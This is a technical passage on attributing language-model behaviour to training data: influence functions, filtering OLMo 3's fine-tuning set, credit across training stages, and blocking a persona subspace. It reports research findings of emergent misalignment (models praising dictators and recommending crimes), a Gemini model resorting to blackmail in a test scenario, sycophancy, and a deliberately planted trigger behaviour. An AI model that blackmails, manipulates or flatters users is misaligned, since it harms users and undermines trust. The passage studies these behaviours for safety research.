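Here B(D) is the measured behaviour of a model trained on D, and E averages over random seeds. If S contains a single example, this is leave-one-out retraining.

The result is a total effect. Without the example, the weights differ from the moment the model would have seen it. The model then learns slightly different things from every later example and ends up with different activations and answers. The experimenter holds none of this fixed. (If the model writes some of its own later training data, those have to be free to change too.)

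The effect of deleting training examples, like other effects of training data, depends on the training recipe, including the data that remain. Bouadi and colleagues keep the number of training updates the same after a deletion, so the model trains on the remaining examples more often.

Testing each of 25,000 examples this way would take 25,000 training runs, and many more to average out the differences between random seeds. Researchers therefore usually estimate which examples matter most and then delete the top-ranked ones together.

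### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of an example without retraining. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. If one example, z, gets a little extra weight in that average, the best θ shifts slightly. The resulting rate of change in any smooth measure f of the model's behaviour is

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

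The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on z fastest, and ∇f(θ) is the direction that raises the behaviour measure f fastest. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes how the average loss curves around θ. It is included because a small change to the training loss moves the weights further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. Deleting z reduces its coefficient in the average loss from 1/N to 0, so the predicted change in f is −influence(z)/N.

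A model with a single weight θ, trained on ten numbers z with the loss ½(θ − z)², learns their average. Suppose the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. The gradient for that number is 5 − 14 = −9 and H is 1, so its influence on the average is 9. The formula predicts that deleting it lowers the average by 9/10 = 0.9, to 4.1. Retraining on the other nine numbers gives the true average, 36/9 = 4.

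The gap can be much wider for a large network. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) lists these sources of error:

- The calculation starts from the finished weights, so it resembles a little extra fine-tuning more than training from scratch.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, where the formula assumes the model to be.
- The formula treats the effect of a deletion as a straight line and ignores how it curves.
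- The software only approximates the part of the formula that involves H⁻¹.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that large networks also tend to have many equally good sets of weights, in which case H may have no inverse. H is too large to store anyway. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC, a common approximation, uses two matrices of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects their scale.

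*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that, for a network that hasn't fully converged, the influence function formula approximates the effect of changing the weight on a single example while penalising any move away from the model's present predictions and parameters. Unlike leave-one-out retraining, this describes how the finished model would respond to a small change and omits how the example's absence would have changed the rest of training.

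Influence scores can still help in choosing what to delete. Bouadi and colleagues used 5,000 synthetic tasks to train a small model that classifies table rows, then tested it on 22 real datasets using ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered the average ROC-AUC by 0.013, while removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 (standard deviation 0.004). Removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised it by 0.003.

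Removing the top 10% did no more damage (0.012) than removing the top 5%. If the effects of single tasks simply added up, it should have done more, although differences this small could be noise. Ranking tasks by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the test cases did worse than choosing at random.

### Tracing an attention head to its training text

The behaviour f can also be what one component of the model does. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the model has just read "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B".

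They set f to the amount that one such head adds to the logit of the right token in random repeated sequences. They then calculated the gradients and the Hessian for that head's weights alone:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ_head)ᵀ H_head⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_head)

Chen and colleagues' score therefore covers only the direct effect of a training text on an induction head. The text can also affect the head indirectly, by changing an earlier head that feeds into it. Deleting the text and retraining measures both effects together.

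The researchers used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored every training sequence from the period when the head forms, about a million sequences for the smallest model. Repetitive material such as XML, LaTeX, code and long strings of gibberish scored highest. The researchers then retrained the models with the original data order and seeds. In some runs they ignored the gradients from the top-scoring sequences, at most about 10% of the total, and in others they inserted extra copies of those sequences.

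Ignoring the top-scoring sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and adding extra copies made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random sequences had little effect. The researchers also inserted sequences that matched the top-scoring ones in repeated word pairs and triples, subject area and unpredictability. The matched sequences had a smaller effect than the top-scoring ones, so the scores reflected more than simple repetition.

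However, none of the sequences was essential. The models eventually reached similar induction scores with or without the changes, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the period. The top-scoring text seems to affect how soon an induction head forms more than whether one does. In the largest of the four models, some heads grew stronger as others weakened, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

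### Do the heads mediate in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions. Chen and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50. In-context learning and the induction heads both got worse when they ignored the top-scoring sequences, and both improved when they added copies. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they accept that unmeasured confounders may remain.

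The experiment shows that the data affect both the heads and in-context learning. Either of these graphs would produce that result:

repetitive text → induction heads → in-context learning

induction heads ← repetitive text → other components → in-context learning

In the second graph, the heads contribute nothing to in-context learning. Repetitive text could plausibly work this way, since it may also train MLPs and other heads to use context. The text would then confound the heads' effect on in-context learning.

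To tell the graphs apart, a researcher has to set the heads' activations directly. One could take the model trained on extra copies, give its induction heads the activations they have in the ordinary model, and measure how much of the gain disappears. This would be the natural indirect effect from the treated state. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues disabled the target head during an artificial copying task, which lowered the logit of the correct token. This shows that the head helps with copying, but not that it accounts for the gain on ordinary text.

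Other experiments suggest that the heads mediate part of the effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in several small models. In three of them, including Pythia-160M, this harmed in-context copying significantly more than disabling random heads. The effect was weak in the GPT-2 family, and disabling the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites a finding that removing a small fraction of induction heads cut the benefit of prompt examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

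### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

Developers would like to remove unwanted behaviour by using attribution to find the examples that cause it, then training without them. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried this on OLMo 3 7B, whose training data are public. They started from the model after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They then used low-rank fine-tuning on about 25,000 prompts with model answers, a 1% sample of the set OLMo's developers had used.

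They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal views
- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked all the examples in four main ways. They calculated influence functions with EK-FAC. They trained a probe to separate the activations of answers that showed the behaviour from those that didn't. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read and score every example. They also adapted Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, comparing the shift fine-tuning caused in the model's activations on each example with the shift it caused on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

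The researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with removing an equal number at random. Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, except for refusal. Removing the examples selected by the probe appeared to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but the retrained model behaved as if it had barely been fine-tuned, so its low score is weak evidence about the effect of those particular examples.

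Only about 0.2% of the examples contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid", so removing 10% of the examples could have deleted all of them. The model still used the phrase as often as before. This result is less conclusive if the methods missed some of those examples. The language-model judge, for example, had instructions to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference.

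Rosser and Lee also trained the model on coding examples alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after the full training. Refusal did not increase. Adding the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal to the coding data was enough to bring refusal back, and removing such examples from the full set weakened it.

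### The positive control

A failure to beat random removal could mean that the attribution methods don't work. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such narrow bad advice can make a model give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. They then removed half of the 12,000 examples, chosen in different ways, and retrained.

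| How they chose the 6,000 to remove | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shifts | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 0 | 0.00% |

Filtering with the judge removed nearly all the risky examples and eliminated the misalignment, so filtering can work. Filtering with influence functions reduced misalignment barely more than random removal did. The difference was 1.8 percentage points, which is roughly one standard error with about 800 test answers per model, before counting variation between training runs. Influence functions also left fewer risky examples in place than the activation method but about twice as much misalignment, so which examples remain evidently matters as well as how many.

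The control was a much easier task than the main experiment because the risky examples all came from one recognisable source, made up half the data, and had no counterpart among the harmless conversations. It rules out a general failure of the judge and the probe, but it doesn't show that they could detect a cause spread thinly across 25,000 varied examples.

Random removal halved the number of risky examples, but about three quarters of the misalignment remained. The risky examples were therefore mildly redundant, since the second half had added less misalignment than the first.

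### How redundancy hides an effect

Suppose every fine-tuning example, whatever its subject, pushes the model towards answering like a chatbot assistant, and that an assistant presents both sides of a question. Let the strength of the behaviour after n examples be 1 − e^(−n/1,000), which rises quickly and then levels off. For comparison, suppose each example adds an equal share of the behaviour.

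| Examples used | Each adds an equal share | All lead to one state |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 22,500 (10% deleted) | 90% | 100% |
| 18,750 (25% deleted) | 75% | 100% |
| 2,500 (coding only) | 10% | 92% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, deleting any 25% of the examples has no visible effect. The leave-one-out effect of a single example is less than a trillionth, and the 25,000 effects add up to less than a billionth, although the examples together produce the whole behaviour. A perfect influence function would correctly give every example a score of almost zero.

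This case has the same structure as the earlier one in which either the cause or the mediator was enough for the outcome, but with many more routes. Deletion measures what an example adds when all the others are present. Shapley's method averages what an example adds over every order of adding the examples, and would give each one an equal share of 1/25,000. Those shares describe the cause of the behaviour better, but they wouldn't help a developer choose which tenth of the data to delete.

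### Which explanation fits OLMo 3?

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for their results. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through faint signals spread over all the data, or the model may have had the behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of one or more assistant-like characters that many kinds of data can bring out.

If the signals were spread out and added up, training on coding examples alone should have produced much weaker behaviours. For most of the seven behaviours it didn't, which fits the last column of the table better. In one series of runs, the researchers removed more and more of the examples the judge had ranked for both-sides answers. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when they removed examples at random. This is consistent with a spread-out cause, but also with a general loss of assistant-like behaviour. Models that scored lower on a behaviour often also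 gave fewer usable answers.

To test whether the behaviours were present before fine-tuning, Rosser and Lee looked for them in the mid-trained model. Comparing the two models is difficult because only 14.5% of the mid-trained model's answers counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 49% of the fine-tuned model's. Rosser and Lee first compared only the usable answers. But fine-tuning changes which answers are usable, so this selects on a mediator, and the two models' usable answers may be to different kinds of questions.

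Their second check avoids this selection by starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," a common opening, and letting it continue. For some behaviours, these checks closed the whole gap between the models. A gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that coding examples had produced least well. The opening had no effect on refusal.

In a further test, the researchers took answers from the published OLMo 3 model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue. It continued much as the published model did for most behaviours, except refusal and validating feelings. In mediation analysis, the opening of the answer is a mediator, and giving the mid-trained model the fine-tuned model's opening measures a natural indirect effect from the untreated state. A large effect shows that the mid-trained model can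 produce the behaviour after a suitable opening, but not that it would often write such an opening itself. The opening may also already commit the model to what follows.

Mid-training could explain this early presence, because its data include a collection that OLMo's developers later reused for fine-tuning. Even if an example is deleted from the fine-tuning set, the model may therefore have already trained on similar ones. Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training, when only 0.6% of its answers were usable. After longer fine-tuning, it developed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for validating feelings, and coding examples reproduced the behaviours less fully. Mid-training therefore probably explains some of the resistance to filtering, but not all of it.

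The two explanations are compatible. An assistant-like state could form in mid-training, in fine-tuning or in both, and many kinds of examples could strengthen it. If the state corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, researchers can try to block that direction. Refusal seems to depend on more specific examples, which would explain why filtering works for it.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

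Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, describes a case in which replacing examples removed a behaviour and deleting them didn't. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. In one version of the data, a later Gemini model had written the answers. The other version kept the answers OLMo's developers had used, which came from other companies' models.

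After training on Gemini's answers, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared after training on the other answers. The prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the answers.

The researchers then changed only the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date:

| Prompts that mention dates | All other prompts | Doubts about the date |
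|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Other models' answers | Yes |
| Other models' answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost unchanged |

The same pattern appeared for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts. In the date experiment, Gemini's answers about dates are enough to cause the doubts when the other answers come from elsewhere. The doubts also persist without Gemini's date answers, as long as the remaining answers are Gemini's.

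Replacing the date answers removes Gemini's examples and also adds examples of a model that accepts the date, so the second row does not show that the date answers are the only cause. The new answers may outweigh what the remaining Gemini answers imply, whereas deletion leaves nothing to oppose those remaining answers. Replacement is still the better choice for a developer who wants to remove the behaviour, because it works. But a researcher who wants to know what the original examples contributed has to count the new answers as part of the intervention.

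Google DeepMind also compared these behaviours with a third, expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong. This third behaviour depended on the prompts and hardly at all on which model had written the answers, so the researchers doubt that a single "Gemini-ness" state explains all three. Blackmail also increased when they used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts that at least one model had refused, less than 1% of the data. Many small subsets may each be enough to cause blackmail, which would make it especially hard to filter out.

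### Random and same-topic controls

Deleting any large set of examples can change a model, because it then has less varied data to learn from. Random removal measures this change. Subtracting it from the effect of targeted removal gives the effect of deleting the targeted examples rather than others. For a redundant behaviour, this difference is close to zero even if both deletions weaken the behaviour considerably, so a study should report both effects and the difference.

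A stricter control draws the random examples from the same topic. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* to study which parts of OLMo 3's pretraining data support different abilities. They sorted 5.68 million documents into 24 topics and 24 formats and scored each document's influence on four benchmarks. Within each topic, they made the model unlearn either the highest-scoring documents or an equal number of random ones.

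Matlin and colleagues report how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the high-scoring documents:

| Benchmark | Extra loss in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 1.60 (1.3 to 2.2) |
| MMLU, science and maths | 0.20 (−0.03 to 0.55) |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 (−0.18 to 0.42) |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 (−0.43 to −0.09) |

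For SocialIQA, the scores clearly identified documents that mattered more than others on the same topic. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Unlearning also differs from retraining because it pushes a finished model away from certain documents, which can damage abilities the model would have learned from other text anyway.

The topics may still matter despite the near-zero results. Suppose unlearning the highest-scoring literary documents lowers performance by 5 points, random literary documents by 4, and random documents from the whole collection by 1. The same-topic comparison gives an effect of 1 point, and the comparison with the whole collection gives 4. Most of the drop comes from losing literature, and matching on topic subtracts that part.

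Topic is a mediator here because choosing documents by their score changes how much literature the model loses, which changes its accuracy. Matching documents by topic removes this effect, which is right for testing whether the scores can tell one literary document from another but wrong for measuring how much the high-scoring documents contribute in total. Matlin and colleagues also ran a control with random documents from the whole collection, which can reveal the effect of topic.

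Bouadi and colleagues separate the same two questions in their synthetic data, where some tasks contained a shortcut, a misleading clue to the right answer. On a test of shortcut-related behaviour, removing the highest-scoring shortcut tasks lowered performance by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for removing random shortcut tasks. The difference of 0.027 shows that the scores distinguished among shortcut tasks. The 0.016 drop combines the effect of losing shortcut tasks in general with the effect of having fewer tasks. Separating these effects would require removing the same number of tasks at random from the whole dataset.

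## Does early training get credit for what it changes in later training?

An example's total effect includes everything it changes in later training, so a method that holds the later training data fixed can miss part of it. In the deletion experiments described so far, the remaining examples stayed as they were. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. An early example changes the model, and the changed model then writes different answers to train on:

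early example → model → later training data → final behaviour

The later data are therefore a mediator. The early example also has a direct effect, because part of its change to the weights would remain no matter what data came next.

### A two-step example

Suppose a model recommends urgent care for 20% of dangerous symptoms, and training on one early example raises this to 50%. The model then writes one answer of its own. If that answer recommends urgent care, it is rewarded, and training on it raises the rate by 40 percentage points. Otherwise, it gets no reward and the rate stays the same.

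| | Rate before the later answer | Final rate if that answer recommends urgent care | Final rate if it doesn't | Average final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the early example | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Without it | 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% |

The total effect of the early example is 42 points. To measure it, a researcher has to remove the example and let the model write a new answer.

Replaying the log takes less compute. The early example is removed, but the model is trained on the same later answer as before. The final rate is then 30 points lower, whichever answer the log contains. Replay leaves out the other 12 points of the early example's effect, which arise because the example makes the rewarded answer 30 points more likely and that answer raises the final rate by 40 points (0.3 × 40 = 12).

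Replay measures the early example's direct effect with the later data fixed as they were when the example was included. The natural direct effect defined earlier fixes the later data as they would be without it. Both effects are 30 points here, but they can differ if the early example changes how much the model learns from later answers.

RL researchers have also held the data fixed in live experiments. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an active agent generates data and a passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order.

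### When a log is enough

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, defines the total effect of one training event. Everything up to and including the event stays as it happened. The researcher then changes how much the model learns from the event and lets the changed model generate the rest of its data. For a small change in the event's weight, the effect on the final behaviour F has two parts:

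influence = E[replay influence] + Σ_c Q̇(c) · F(c)

Here c is a possible sequence of later data, F(c) is the final behaviour it leads to in the ordinary run, and Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes with the event's weight. The second term is zero if the later data don't depend on the model, as in pretraining on a fixed collection of text.

Rege proves that replay cannot recover the second term in general, even if the researcher can replay every possible log. In the proof, the final model depends only on a second piece of data, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the ordinary run. Replaying any log without the first event gives the same final model, so replay shows no effect. The true influence is γ/4, where γ is how strongly the second piece of data responds to the state of the model. Ordinary runs look the same whatever γ is, because the first event has its usual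 weight in all of them, so they cannot show how a different weight would have changed the later data.

A log is enough if the model affects its later data only through its choice of actions, and the researcher knows how likely each model was to choose each action. The researcher can then reweight the log, much as in inverse probability weighting. In the two-step example, the logged model recommends urgent care half the time, and the model without the early example would do so 20% of the time. Logs with that recommendation get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the others get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The average final rate without the early example is 0.5 × 0.4 × 60% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 20% = 28%, which is correct.

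This also requires that the original model had some chance of writing any answer the changed model might write. A language model that answers a fixed list of prompts may meet both conditions, but for long answers the weights can vary so much that the estimate is very noisy. The first condition fails if the developer picks new prompts in response to the model's current weaknesses and doesn't record how they were picked.

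### How much replay misses

Replay can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Rege studies a learner that chooses repeatedly between two options and becomes more likely to repeat a choice that is rewarded. The update is larger when the choice was less likely. An early reward for option 1 makes that option more likely, so a second reward for it produces a smaller update. Under replay, where the log is fixed, the learner can end up less inclined to choose option 1 than it would have been without the early reward. With fresh data, the early reward also makes the learner choose option 1 more often, which outweighs the smaller update. If option 1 is always rewarded, option 2 is rewarded 95% of the time and the second update is large, Rege's formulas can give an influence of −0.02 under replay and +0.23 with fresh data.

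For this learner, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the gap to about a quarter but the effect only to about half. This assumes a fixed number of rounds, but developers who lower the learning rate often train for longer, so small gaps can add up over more rounds.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimated how much training samples influenced the model, with and without their indirect effect through later data, and compared both estimates with the results of removing samples and retraining. On two simulated robots, over two rounds of training, the correlation was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, whether or not the estimate included the indirect effect. Correlations this low are weak evidence that the indirect effect is unimportant. On FrozenLake, a small navigation game where the learning rate was 50 times as high, including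 the indirect effect raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.69, though the lower figure has a standard error of 0.16. Liu and colleagues say it is still an open question when the indirect effect dominates.

### Finding the answers that taught a behaviour

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution methods can find the self-written answers that taught a language model a behaviour. The test, BehaviorTrace, plants a behaviour with a known cause in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters:

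1. A warm-up of ordinary fine-tuning on ten examples links the nonsense word "frobnitz" in a prompt to "QZXBT" in the answer.
2. The model then trains for 1,000 steps with GRPO, an RL method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.
3. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the answers can earn a large bonus if they contain QZXBT.
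4. Twenty new prompts containing "frobnitz" measure how often the trained model writes QZXBT.

Evidence that the bonus matters comes from an earlier version, in which the bonus continued throughout training. Removing the answers that had received it and retraining lowered the rate of QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers at random did not change the rate.

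In the main experiment, Nautiyal ranked all the training answers using gradient methods related to influence functions. Between 38% and 42% of the top-ranked answers had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking by the *size* of the gradient alone, without reference to QZXBT, did about as well, and matched or beat the best of the other methods in two runs out of three. GRPO makes no update when all answers in a group score the same, and the bonus created differences in score. A large gradient therefore identified the steps at which the model was learning, regardless of what it learned.

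Among the early steps that changed the model, every method in this test was within about 3 percentage points of chance. Even a perfect method could have beaten chance by only about 11 points, because all the answers from one step shared a single gradient.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) measures influence only within a recent batch of data. A baseline modelled on this method found none of the answers that had earned the bonus, because it looked only at late answers.

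To distinguish individual answers, Nautiyal had the model write new ones at step 100 and computed a gradient for each. Each method was scored by how often it ranked an answer with QZXBT above one without it from the same group, where guessing gives 50%. Ranking answers by the probability the model gave them did at least as well as any gradient method. By step 100, 82% to 93% of answers contained QZXBT, so the model gave a low probability to answers that didn't.

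Nautiyal calls this probability a confound and controls for it. Strictly, it is closer to a mediator, since containing QZXBT makes an answer more probable, which in turn affects its gradient. Controlling for it is still right here, because the question is whether the gradient responds to the behaviour itself. The results then varied from run to run:

| Run | Ranked by direction of gradient | Ranked by size of gradient |
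|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 73% |
| 2 | 62% | 52% |
| 3 | 63% | 74% |

When the model from the second run wrote a new set of answers, the 62% fell to 53%, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. An experimenter with only one run or one set of answers could have reached either conclusion. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone was more consistent, pointing towards the behaviour in all three runs. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole answers.

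The behaviour also varied between runs with identical settings. The three final models wrote QZXBT in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Training on self-written answers can amplify chance differences. In the two-step example, one randomly written answer determines whether the final rate is 90% or 50%. Measuring the total effect of an early answer therefore takes many runs with and without it. The gradient scores in BehaviorTrace don't measure that effect, because they compare each answer directly with the behaviour and leave out how it changed later answers.

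### Credit among training stages

The warm-up also deserves some credit for QZXBT. Nautiyal needed it for the bonus to work, and in one run of the earlier version, the model still produced QZXBT on about 65% of test prompts after the answers that had earned the bonus were removed. Larger models go through pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training, and the same question of credit arises for each stage.

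Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the behaviour of the actual model minus the behaviour of a model that skipped the stage but went through all the later ones:

effect of stage S = B(all stages) − B(all stages except S)

As with deleting examples, this is a total effect if the later data are fixed in advance. If a later stage uses RL, measuring the total effect also requires the model to write new answers in that stage. The estimator uses the recorded data, so for RL it would miss the effect of changes in those answers, as replay does.

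The estimator avoids retraining by adding up the approximate effects of every update in the stage. The possible error grows exponentially with the number of updates that follow, so pretraining is the hardest stage to assess. The researchers compared their estimates with the results of skipping a stage and retraining, using photographs of faces, online comments and chest X-rays, and found correlations from 0.55 to 0.98. They did not test the method on the full training of a large language model.

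### Effects that need a later stage

Skipping one stage at a time can give more than one stage credit for the same effect. Suppose a developer adds stories about manipulative characters to mid-training and later runs RL, and that the model manipulates users at these rates:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stories | 2% | 5% |
| With the stories | 4% | 40% |

Together, the stories and RL raise the rate by 38 points, and 33 of those points appear only when both are present. The way to divide them depends on the method:

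| Method | Stories | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model before and after each stage | 2 | 36 |
| Skip one stage and run the other | 35 | 36 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 18.5 | 19.5 |

Comparing the model before and after each stage gives all 33 points to whichever stage came last. Skipping stages counts them twice.

The case for holding the early stage responsible is that, if the developer is going to run RL anyway, leaving out the stories prevents 35 of the 38 points. Developers also choose early training data with later stages in mind. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing mid-training data for the skills that RL will need, not only for pre-RL scores.

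A controlled experiment shows how much a later training stage can depend on an earlier one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems set in different contexts. One context appeared in pretraining only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in that context. When they made up 1% or more, the same RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. Measuring the effect of that 1% only before RL would miss this contribution.

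The argument against crediting the stories with the full effect is that they added only 2 points on their own, and the rest depended on someone's decision to run RL. If a different company ran RL on published weights, that company could have tested the result and changed its training. Crediting an early stage with every effect that depends on it would also make pretraining responsible for almost everything a model does, since a model without it could barely write a sentence.

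On this view, it makes sense to look for the stage at which a behaviour appears. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The increase persisted through the later RL stage. It is therefore sensible to try to prevent the behaviour during DPO, but the comparison doesn't show that DPO would have had the same effect on a different starting model.

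*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes the same point about its own experiments, since each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. It therefore compares five training sequences, including fine-tuning followed by GRPO, with and without DPO in between. The difference between the final models from those two sequences is the total effect of DPO, including any change in how the model responded to GRPO.

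Early training causally contributes to effects that also need a later stage, but the size of its contribution should be reported along with which later stages took place. In the example, "35 points if RL follows, 2 if it doesn't" is more informative than either number alone. These are the controlled direct effects of the stories with and without RL. If the stories also influence whether the developer runs RL, their total effect includes that influence.

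Blame also depends on what each developer could have foreseen and prevented, which none of these numbers measures. Zhang, Du and colleagues warn against treating their scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices. A company that publishes weights can foresee some later effects by testing the kinds of fine-tuning its users are likely to do, and the case for it sharing the blame is stronger when such a test would have revealed the effect.

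## Does training data act through an internal representation, and can blocking it show this?

A training example can affect a model's behaviour through later training data or through a representation inside the network. Researchers can test for the second route by blocking the representation during training. If the behaviour then fails to appear, it needed either that representation or something else that the block disabled. If the behaviour still appears, the data may normally act through the representation anyway, because training can produce the same behaviour by another route when that one is blocked.

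### Emergent misalignment

Several recent experiments of this kind concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples produces bad behaviour on other, unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that weren't about code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

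Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the first, the model already has a general representation of what kind of character is writing, and bad examples shift it towards a reckless or malicious one:

bad examples → persona representation → answers on every subject

In the second, some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too, and no such representation is needed.

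Training on different kinds of bad examples can have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On questions outside these subjects, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned, respectively. All three models had also become more likely to give misaligned answers that the medical model had written. A shared mediator would produce this pattern, but so could separate changes with similar results.

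Measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the method used. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48. Another language model usually scores the answers, and a common rule counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. A representation could therefore mediate one kind of misbehaviour but not another without the overall rate showing it.

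### Three tests for a mediator

| Test | Procedure | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Block during training | Remove the representation at every training step, then lift the block and test the model | Does the behaviour form without it? |
| Block afterwards | Train normally, then remove the representation while the model answers | Does the finished model need it to show the behaviour? |
| Add without the data | Insert the representation into the original model | Can it produce the behaviour by itself? |

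Each test needs a matched random control, because disturbing a network in any way can change its answers.

None of the three interventions measures a natural effect exactly. Blocking the representation after training sets the mediator to zero, a chosen value that may differ from its value in the original model. Adding the representation resembles measuring a natural indirect effect from the untreated state, but the researcher decides how much to add. Blocking it during training changes what the model learns from every example, so the result is the effect of the data under a different training procedure.

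### Finding the representation before training

Nadaf looked for a persona representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training on bad examples:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral instruction.
2. It then processes the same answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the writer as reckless and once after one that describes the writer as careful.
3. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a difference that the words of the answer cannot explain, because they are identical.
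4. Repeating this for many questions yields a few directions that capture most of the difference. Together they form the persona subspace.

The subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.0008. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

This subspace existed before the bad examples could have created it, whereas a direction found by comparing a misaligned model with the original could be a by-product of the misalignment. However, the subspace's presence alone doesn't show that it affects behaviour.

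### Blocking it during training

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. At three middle layers, the block replaced the activations h with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are up to four perpendicular directions that span the persona subspace at that layer. This removes the part of h inside the subspace and leaves the rest of its 5,120 dimensions unchanged. It also stops the training signal from passing back through the removed directions.

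| During training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No block | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace blocked | 0.0% |
| Random subspace blocked | 27.5% |

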